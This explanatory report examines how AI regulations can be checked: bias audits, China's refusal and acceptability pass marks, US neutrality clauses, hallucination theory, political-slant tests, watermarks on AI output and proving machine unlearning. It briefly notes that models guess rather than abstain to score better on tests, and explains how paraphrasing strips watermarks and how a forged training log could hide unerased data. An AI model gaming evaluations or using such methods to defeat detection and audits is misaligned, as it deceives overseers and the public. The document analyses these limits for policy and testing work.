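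An inspector can verify most of these duties by reading a company's notices and records, which is an improvement over a duty whose limits nobody could state in advance. But the new law no longer requires companies to look for differences between groups. A rejected applicant may learn that a program influenced the decision and ask a person to reconsider it, but her file would not show either of them that the program selects, for example, half as many women as men. The reviewer may also share the program's bias or adopt it, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. General anti-discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but the state's AI law no longer requires companies to gather the evidence an applicant would need to rely on it.

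### Sensitive data for bias tests in the EU

To calculate any of these statistics, someone has to know which group each applicant belongs to. American employers often ask applicants for their race and sex. In the EU, the GDPR generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a provider can compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another.

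Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems, who must examine their data for biases and take measures against them, to use sensitive data for this purpose where strictly necessary. The European Union's 2026 amendment moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. An employer that buys a CV-sorting program may therefore use sensitive data about its own applicants to test it for bias. The recitals give another example, tools that assess applications for public permits or licences. The amendment states that this wider permission creates no obligation to test.

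To use the sensitive data, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also limit access, record why it needed the sensitive data, keep the data from "other parties" and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

These conditions protect applicants' privacy but make the results harder to check. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would prevent an independent auditor from seeing applicants' ethnic origin, which an auditor in New York can see. A lawyer might argue that an auditor working on the company's behalf is not another party. If the company deleted the data and kept only the totals for each group, an inspector who arrived a year later could recalculate the impact ratios, but she could not check whether the company had put people in the right groups or left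 some of them out.

A planned European standard, prEN 18283, covers measuring and managing bias in AI systems. It could require providers to report selection rates, error rates and precision together for each group, which would stop them from publishing only the most favorable measure. Somebody would still have to choose the cut-off for the two groups of 1,000 applicants.

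## Truthful and neutral output (China's generative AI rules and US federal procurement)

An auditor can count how many men and women a hiring tool selects, but someone has to judge whether each sentence a chatbot writes is true or politically slanted. China and the United States both have rules on truthful and neutral output. Chinese assessors check whether the share of sampled text that passes meets a fixed rate, while American agencies rely mainly on documents and contract terms.

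### From "true and accurate" to effective measures

In April 2023, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be "true and accurate", so a single wrong date would have broken the rule. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 instead require providers to take effective measures to improve the accuracy and reliability of what their services generate. A provider that reduces its chatbot's share of wrong answers from 30% to 25% can claim to have done that.

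The details are in a technical standard. The national committee for cybersecurity standards wrote the first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) contains these minimum figures:

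| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, with software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
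| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to subversion, pornography, nine kinds of discrimination and privacy breaches. The main text sets the 90% minimum, while an appendix marked "for reference" gives the sample sizes and refusal rates. The standard is formally voluntary, but it supports the registration process for chatbots that could influence public opinion.

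The refusal tests are a sensible addition because they require a chatbot to answer harmless questions. Without them, a chatbot could score 100% for acceptable answers by refusing every question. The software check on training data is weaker. Providers must filter their data before training and may use keyword lists and classification models to do this. If an assessor then checks the data with the same tools, nearly all of it will pass, including any unacceptable content the tools cannot recognise.

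### What a 90% pass rate implies

If exactly 100 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, the chatbot passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on such questions runs from about 8% to 12%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 11% would pass about 17% of the time. If its developer could repeat the test with fresh samples, for five attempts in total, the chance of passing at least once would be about 60%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 10%, a tester could allow only about 84 failures.

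None of this measures how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. That rate is probably lower than in the test, because the question bank concentrates on risky topics. The provider may also carry out the assessment and build the question bank itself, which gives it a reason to write easy questions.

A chatbot can also get a high overall score while failing every question on one subject. The bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, but only 50 of them have to concern "false and harmful information". A random sample of 1,000 questions from the smallest permitted bank might include 25 of these. A chatbot could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%.

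### Acceptable answers and true ones

Only two of the 31 risks directly concern falsehood. One is the false and harmful information just mentioned, which excludes harmless errors. The other, listed for sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling, is content grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception". Providers must also use technical measures to reduce errors, but the assessor checks this by reading the providers' technical documents. The standard sets no minimum share of true answers.

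The test is a fair measure of conformity with China's content rules, but passing it is little evidence of truthfulness. An answer that gets the writer Lu Xun's birth year wrong by three years would probably pass, while a correct account of a famine or a violent crackdown might fail because harming the "national image" is one of the listed risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Chinese standards as a response to the leadership's concern about output that the Communist Party finds objectionable, and questions how closely companies will follow them as they rush to develop new models.

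### Truth-seeking as a contract term

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets requirements for large language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

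The Office of Management and Budget, which directs federal procurement policy, had to turn this into instructions. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set no maximum error rate and prescribed no test. Agencies must request four things from the seller:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, known as a card
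- guides for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency that wants more information can request the results of bias tests or the standing instructions that the developer gives the model, but where practicable it should avoid demanding the model's weights. Contracts should make the requirements material to payment, so that the agency can terminate the contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation.

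The documents are useful because an official can read a standing instruction and see whether it favours a party. But a slant may also come from millions of training examples, and nobody can tell from those what the developer intended. The documents also contain only what the developer has measured, using methods it chose.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further, with a contract clause under which a model's default answers may not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for systematic bias, recheck compliance every year and fix problems at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they do not. For truthfulness, a contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual output. The clause sets no passing threshold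 for neutrality or truthfulness. It does not cover the contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities.

### How the demand softened in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, wrote its own clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and did not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The draft named no dogma of the political right, so a tester who followed its wording might look harder for left-wing slant than for right-wing slant.

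In June, GSA requested comments on a revised draft. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an industry coalition objected that contractors who supply other companies' models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The software company Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the autumn version mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", as well as the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on 19 October, and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that formal rulemaking will follow. The order's principles still apply elsewhere. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*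 (Harper, 2026) describes an October memo to the Pentagon's acquisition leaders that supports both principles. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it.

GSA's clause also lets the government run automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and suspend the model's use at any time. Such tests could provide better evidence than the seller's documents. The March draft did not require the government to disclose its test questions. Keeping them secret stops developers from training a model on the test, but also from disputing a bad question. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that makes output materially more biased or less truthful. They need a measure of bias to know when this has happened, and the quoted terms do not supply one.

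### Questions without an agreed answer

Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. Economists disagree, and the answer depends on the size of the increase and the local labour market. A truthful reply would describe the disagreement, but there is no reference answer for how much space each side should get.

Truthfulness and neutrality can also conflict. Vaccines do not cause autism, and a chatbot that gave equal weight to the claim that they do would mislead its users. Yet the correct answer would violate the Department of Energy's ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint if the ban were read literally. A sensible contracting officer would not read it that way, but she would have to decide which claims are really in dispute.

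Answers also change with the wording of the question. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Paul Röttger and colleagues gave models a popular questionnaire that places people on a political map. The models' answers changed when the researchers rephrased the statements, used a different method to force a choice, or let the models reply freely. A score from one fixed questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of how a model will answer officials who write their own questions.

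### Why some errors are hard to avoid

Even when a question has one right answer, a model may be unable to determine it. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved such a limit for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024).

Say that a training text contains 10,000 statements of somebody's birthday, and that 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. A standard statistical estimate of the chance that the next such statement from the same source would concern somebody new is

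2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

About 20% of the birthdays stated by a model that closely imitates the source will therefore be for new people. The model can only guess these, and a guess is right about once in 365 times, so almost 20% of its birthday statements will be false. The theorem's lower bound on the rate of false statements is roughly the share of facts that appear once, minus small corrections. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the source.

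*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions. It links writing true statements to the easier task of recognising them. A model that often misjudges whether a statement is true will also generate false ones, at a rate of at least about twice its rate of misjudgement, again minus corrections.

Neither proof makes error inevitable for every system. A program that looks up birthdays in a correct list and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no mistakes. But most tests give no points for that reply, so a model scores better by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability p, answering pays only when

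p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, or p > t

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. This scoring would be a workable test of the executive order's requirement that models acknowledge uncertainty, at least for questions with known answers, but someone in the government would have to choose t.

### How often models are wrong

OpenAI published figures in 2025 that show why the scoring matters. It compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 short factual questions:

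| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.01 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −0.56 |

The older model, o4-mini, gives slightly more right answers but almost three times as many wrong ones. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would pick the model that is worse for most purposes. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, both models score lower than one that never answers. The questions are deliberately hard, though, so neither error rate applies to everyday use.

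*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used questions closer to everyday ones. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers about the news from four assistants and found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for readers, and newer models have since replaced those in the study. But the method is sound, since the graders knew the news and could check the sources.

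Fewer errors do not always mean less harm. Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox", in which users stop checking a system because it is usually right. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, while the share of answers its users check falls from 60% to 10%. If checking catches every error, the share of answers that mislead users rises from 4% to 4.5%. This increase depends on the large drop in checking. If users still checked 30% of the answers, the share would fall to 3.5%.

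### Measuring political slant

Tests for political slant usually compare a model's answers with one another, which avoids the need for a right answer. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair set the same task from opposite sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and for the Republican approach to health care. A language model graded whether the two replies were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

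The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models tested. Anthropic published the method so that others could repeat it, which partly addresses this concern. A deeper problem is that equal treatment is right only where both sides have a reasonable case.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used five questions on each of about 100 topics, ranging in tone from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. A model graded the answers for faults such as stating political opinions as the answering model's own or covering only one side. Bias appeared mostly in replies to emotionally charged questions. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics, so it would be less reassuring for an agency that uses the model to summarise policy debates.

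For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents perceived most models as leaning left, and Democrats often did too. When the researchers prompted the models to be neutral, respondents perceived less slant.

A model could do well on Anthropic's test and still look left-leaning to the public. It may treat paired requests alike but favour one side when a question is neutral, or people may perceive a slant in a correct answer they dislike. Before an agency can set a pass mark, it has to decide whether neutrality means treating paired requests alike, not taking sides on neutral questions, or appearing unbiased to the public.

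### False statements about real people

European data protection law also applies to some of these errors. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and organisations must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. The Austrian privacy group noyb cited this rule in an April 2024 complaint that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

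The group's complaint of March 2025 concerned a more serious error. A Norwegian user asked ChatGPT about himself, and it produced a false story that he had murdered his children. The story included correct details, such as his home town, so people who knew him might have believed it. Li and colleagues also describe an American law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper report that did not exist.

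Regulators have mostly accepted precautions. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate personal data. It lifted the block in April, after OpenAI said that correcting false information was technically impossible but let people request its erasure. In 2024, a task force of the EU's data protection authorities concluded that warning users about errors is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy requirement. It did not specify an acceptable error rate. Li and colleagues report that Sweden's authority points to measures such as retrieving information from sources, setting confidence thresholds and having people review the output.

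Britain's data protection authority ties the accuracy it requires of an AI system to the system's purpose. A tool for writing fiction doesn't need to be as accurate as a service people consult for facts. This is reasonable, but many people use the same chatbot for both.

Complaints about one person are easier to test than general truthfulness because the right answer is known. A regulator could ask the chatbot 3,000 varied questions about the public figure's birthday. If it never gave a wrong date, the rule of three would put its error rate on such questions below 0.1%. The regulator would have to repeat the test after each update, and nobody could do the same for everyone the chatbot might mention. Blocking a name is also easy to verify, but it removes true information as well as false and affects everyone else with that name.

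## Lasting marks on AI-generated content (EU AI Act, Article 50)

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" to the extent that this is "technically feasible", given the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

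The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, while the high-risk requirements are still at least a year away. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Outsiders can test some of what companies have done to comply.

### Metadata, watermarks and fingerprints

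An image generator might produce a picture of a flooded street that then spreads online as news. The generator's provider could have marked the picture in three ways.

Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the pixels. The generator can use it to record that the picture is artificial and can add a digital signature, which it computes with a secret key. Anyone can then use a matching public key to check that nobody has altered the record since. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that the open standard C2PA is the only technology that meets the EU's criteria for signed metadata.

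Metadata is a weak mark because it is separate from the picture. Social media platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025). Platforms may also ignore metadata that is still there. IPTC describes a March 2026 test in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator as artificial, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

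A watermark is part of the content. An image generator, for example, might make many pixels slightly lighter or darker in a pattern that people cannot see but software can find. The pattern stays in the picture if the metadata is removed, but it becomes harder to find as the picture changes. Often only the provider has the software to look for it. Somebody could also try to copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated.

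To fingerprint a picture, the provider computes a short code from the finished picture and stores it in a database. To check a picture later, the provider computes its code and looks for a close match. YouTube finds copyrighted material this way. Nobody can strip the fingerprint from the picture, because it is stored only in the database. But the method fails if the provider never stored the code or has deleted it, and a heavily edited picture may not match. Keeping records of everything users generate also threatens their privacy.

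### A mark made of word choices

Text copied from a chat window carries no metadata and has no pixels in which to hide a mark, so the mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would do equally well. At each step, the provider's software can use a secret key and the preceding tokens to generate a list of favoured tokens, then make the model slightly more likely to choose from it. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how often the text uses favoured tokens.

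Let T be the number of words in the text, g the share of the vocabulary on each list, and G the number of listed words the detector finds. An unmarked text would contain about gT listed words by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tg(1 − g)). The detector calculates how many standard deviations the text is above that number:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

With 200 words and half the vocabulary on each list, chance alone would give about 100 listed words. If the detector finds 130,

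z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score this high. If someone rewords the text and only 108 listed words remain, z falls to about 1.1. Roughly one unmarked text in seven scores at least that, so the detector can no longer distinguish the reworded text from unmarked text. In a text of 2,000 words, the same share of listed words (54%) would still give a z of about 3.6.

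Editing does more damage than the number of changed words suggests. Each list depends on the words before it, so changing one word also spoils the evidence at the next few positions. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, calculate the effect of random substitutions by an editor who doesn't know the key. If each list depends on the previous h words and the editor replaces a share δ of all words, the share of positions that still carry evidence is

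(1 − δ)^(h + 1)

With h = 4 and one word in ten replaced, this is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The expected number of listed words falls from 130 to about 118, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.5. The text would have to be almost three times as long to reach the original z.

Some passages cannot carry a watermark because their wording is fixed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia". The next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark key cannot affect the choice.

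Anthropic's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024. In the form the companies report using, the watermark does not make any word more likely overall. The key replaces the random number generator that normally chooses between acceptable words. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but somebody who knows pi could recognise the sequence afterwards.

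### What testing can confirm

Anyone with the key can check whether new output carries a mark and measure how often the detector errs. If the detector flags none of 3,000 texts written by people, the rule of three puts its false alarm rate below 0.1% for texts of that kind. The tester can then run the detector on new output from the model and count how many marks it finds.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, made such a measurement with the public version of SynthID-Text and two freely available models. They set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. It found the watermark in 39% of 200-token prose passages and in 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. On program code it did little better than chance, partly because at least a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The watermark changed prose quality no more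 than rerunning the model with different random numbers did. Companies may get better detection from their own systems, which could use stronger settings or a better detector.

Those rates would make single results hard to use. Suppose a fact-checker runs the detector on 1,000 letters of 200 tokens each, 100 of which came from the marked model. It would find 39 of those 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900 letters, so nearly one flag in five would be false. It would also miss 61 marked letters, so the lack of a flag would be poor evidence of a human author. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more marks. Delbianco and colleagues propose a third possible result, "inconclusive", and separate limits for the two kinds of error.

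According to Anthropic, even a correct detection of its watermark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

Outsiders can confirm little about the systems in use. Anthropic states that its watermark contains nothing about the user, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key fits. No outside test could show whether a company did this. An auditor with access to its key records could find out, so the obstacle is access rather than measurement.

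### Can a mark survive any editor?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define robustness as accurate detection under varying conditions, including "both common alterations and adversarial attacks". A tester can apply the common alterations and measure the detection rate again. Adversarial attacks are harder to cover, as they are when testing the resilience of models.

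The strongest guarantee for a watermark would be that no efficient attacker could remove it without spoiling the content. Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that no watermark can meet this standard if the attacker can judge whether a changed version is as good as the original, and can make changes that often preserve quality and can lead to a wide range of other good versions.

A detector must flag only a small share of the possible good answers to a question, or it would wrongly flag many human-written answers. Most good answers are therefore unmarked, and someone who can keep moving from one good answer to another will eventually reach an unmarked one. This argument does not depend on how the watermark works, so a cleverer design would not solve the problem.

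Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the theorem does not make every watermark useless, and Nemecek and colleagues add that it does not show that removal is easy. Most people who forward a text are not trying to defeat a detector, and the mark usually survives light editing in a long passage. Other researchers have proved that certain watermarks survive specified, limited kinds of editing. The theorem's assumptions can also fail, for example when someone rewriting a long engineering report does not notice that a change has introduced a mistake.

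An attacker who can produce equally good text does not need the marked model, but one who can only judge quality may still need it, because judging a text is usually easier than writing it. Anthropic argues that once every word has been replaced, it is debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. This argument is reasonable if a person rewrites the text by hand, but weak if another program does it.

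Detection also has a limit when nobody is attacking. Delbianco and colleagues cite a bound proved by Sadasivan and others:

A ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2

Here A is the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one. The distance d measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never overlap. When d = 0.2, A cannot exceed 0.68 for any detector, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A watermark increases d, and editing the text reduces it again.

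### What "technically feasible" means

Under the guidelines, which are not binding, a solution is technically feasible if a provider can implement it with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still undeveloped or not on the market. Feasibility does not depend on a provider's own resources, so having too few engineers does not excuse a small company. Cost is a separate consideration that matters mainly where marking would be expensive and do little to protect people from deception.

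Under the qualifier, providers do not have to build the watermark that Zhang and colleagues proved impossible. But an inspector cannot use it to decide whether finding 39% of short marked texts is enough. She would need to know what the best available method achieves on similar texts, and there is no recognised benchmark for this. Providers must also update their methods as the state of the art improves, so a detection rate that was acceptable in August may be too low a year later.

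The European Commission also excludes some content from the marking duty. It excludes source code, which removes one of the hardest cases, although Nemecek and colleagues treat code as covered. It also excludes single words, image captions and messages that only machines read. Strictly technical documents need no mark if they stay within a company and meet further conditions. Live content in a video game may be exempt if marking is not feasible, nobody records the content and players know that it is artificial.

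Article 50(2) exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. Under the guidelines, exempt output includes spelling corrections and translations, but summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning. An inspector who sees only the final text may be unable to tell whether the software corrected or rewrote it.

### What the code of practice accepts

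The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) fills in many of the details for companies that sign it. Signatories must combine digitally signed metadata with a watermark for audio, images, video, and text in files such as PDFs. If copying destroyed the metadata in 70% of cases and the watermark in 20%, and the two losses were independent, both would disappear in only 14% of cases. The real figure could be higher, since one edit can damage both.

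Two exceptions allow a single layer. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Metadata alone is enough for products such as car navigation systems, if technical measures keep the output inside the product. Fingerprints and stored logs are optional and never sufficient by themselves.

Signatories must test their marks before release and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. The tests cover:

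- untouched content of varied length, size and meaning
- ordinary processing, such as compression, cropping, printing and scanning, paraphrasing and translation
- malicious attempts to copy, remove or modify a mark

The code requires "low error rates" but gives no number. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, companies test against their own, and the authorities can review the results. The obligation is mainly to follow a process, which includes some measurement. An inspector can verify that a company tested its watermark on translated text, but the company chose the texts and decided which result was good enough.

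Companies may restrict their detectors for free-form text to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because weak results could mislead the public. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector with such restricted access. The error rates justify the restriction, but ordinary readers then cannot check a text themselves.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to query one another's detectors, so that somebody with a suspicious file need not guess which company made it. This could multiply false alarms. If 82 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would flag a given text is

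1 − 0.99^82 ≈ 56%

To keep the combined false alarm rate at 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.012% and would therefore miss many more marks.

Models that anyone can download are harder to cover, because whoever runs the model controls the software that adds the mark. Commenting on the second draft of the code, the human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements for such models. For open-source systems, the final code accepts a note in the documentation that advises users not to remove metadata.

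About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show that their own measures are adequate. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, so an authority can still find that their marks are too weak.

### How many generators comply

Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the duty applied and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them. The figure is a baseline rather than a compliance rate, and it covers only images.

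In August 2026, WITNESS and the online publication Indicator tested 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image made by its own company's generator. EU law gave some of these companies until December to comply, but a Californian law that also requires detectors already applied. A provider without a public detector may still mark its content, but under the guidelines a mark without a means of detection does not satisfy Article 50(2).

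Nobody appears to have published a count since the grace period ended on 2 December. Outsiders could produce one for signed metadata fairly quickly by generating files with each product and opening them in a public checker. For text, they would need access to the detectors. The code allows for benchmarks endorsed by the AI Office. The Office could publish a fixed set of texts and edits and require every provider to report how many marks it finds after each edit, at the same false alarm rate. Inspectors could then check whether marks survive those edits, but not whether they survive others that a determined editor might try.

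## Erasing personal data from a trained model (GDPR, Article 17)

A company that erases someone's data from a model has to show that the data is no longer there, whereas a company that marks its output can simply show an inspector the mark.

Suppose a woman wrote about her depression on a public forum under her own name when she was 19. Ten years later, she asks an AI company that trained a language model on the forum to erase the post. Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies, such as that they have withdrawn their consent or that the organisation no longer needs the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression, scientific research and legal claims, as Ireland's data protection authority explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19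 of the GDPR)*.

The company can easily delete the post from its stored training data, and an inspector can search the storage to check. But *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that deletion does not remove the post's influence on a model already trained on it. Article 17 doesn't mention models. Whether the company must also change its model depends on whether the model contains her personal data.

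### Does a model contain personal data?

In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether trained models contain personal data. The authorities had no common position at the time. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that some models do. A model doesn't store a post it was trained on as a file, but information from the post may remain "absorbed" in its parameters, and somebody may be able to extract it. A model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate her voice always contains personal data. For most other models, authorities have to decide case by case.

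A data protection authority may accept that a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody extracts personal data from the model itself, and that the model reveals such data in its answers, whether or not anyone was looking for it. The authority has to consider all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it, and nobody has a right under Article 17 to have anything erased from it.

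The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". If the company tries to extract the data of 3,000 randomly chosen people and fails every time, then by the rule of three the same extraction method could still work for up to 10,000 people out of 10 million. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

The Board deals with this uncertainty partly by making the company responsible for providing evidence. If an authority cannot confirm from the company's documentation that its measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This is reasonable because the company, unlike the woman, knows how it trained the model.

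The reform of EU data law being negotiated may not settle the question. According to a recital in the European Commission's proposal, models may "in some instances" retain personal data (quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 and want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. The European Parliament will probably not adopt its position before February 2027 (KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026)).

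### What it would mean to unlearn a post

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a model, preferably without retraining it from scratch. Under the strictest definition, the result should be the same as if the developer had never used the data. Training involves chance, such as random starting weights, so the same data can produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the probability of getting a given model by unlearning with the probability of getting it by training without the data.

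Let D be all the training data, U the data to remove, A the training method and M the unlearning method. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) gives this condition for exact unlearning:

distribution of M(A(D), D, U) = distribution of A(D without U)

Exact unlearning requires every possible model to be as likely to result from unlearning as from fresh training without the post. Approximate unlearning only requires the two distributions over models to be close. The paper calls such definitions "generally not auditable" because the auditor has no retrained model to compare with. If the company had already trained one, it could use that model instead of unlearning.

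One approximate method, Amnesiac Machine Learning, records how each batch of training data changed the weights. To unlearn the post, the developer subtracts the changes from the batches that contained it. This is quick, but later batches updated a model that had already learned from the post, so their changes also partly depend on it. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe this weakness in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, then argue more generally against trying to prove unlearning from a model's weights.

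### Why the weights cannot prove erasure

A developer trains a model in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce almost the same average, just as 2, 4 and 9 have the same average as 3, 5 and 7. A batch without the woman's post can therefore change the weights almost exactly as a batch with it did.

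Suppose an inspector asks for the training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the weights saved after it. She repeats the steps and checks that she gets the same saved weights, allowing a small tolerance because different computers round numbers differently. A dishonest company can prepare for this by replacing every batch in the log that contains the post with one that doesn't but produces the same weights within that tolerance. The log then describes a training run that never used the post, even though the saved weights and the model are unchanged.

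If unlearning is defined as having weights that training without the post could have produced, the unchanged model already meets that definition. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the weights nor a log of weights and batches can prove erasure. An auditor can at most establish that the company carried out a particular unlearning procedure.

Their proof that matching batches exist relies on large batches from the same source having similar averages. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and σ² the variance of the change from a single example, added up over all the weights. The probability that a batch's average change is at least a distance d from the overall average is at most

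σ² / (b × d²)

With σ² = 1 and d = 0.1, this is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 0.1% for batches of 100,000. Two batches both within d of the overall average are within 2d of each other, so a company with many large batches to choose from can probably find a match.

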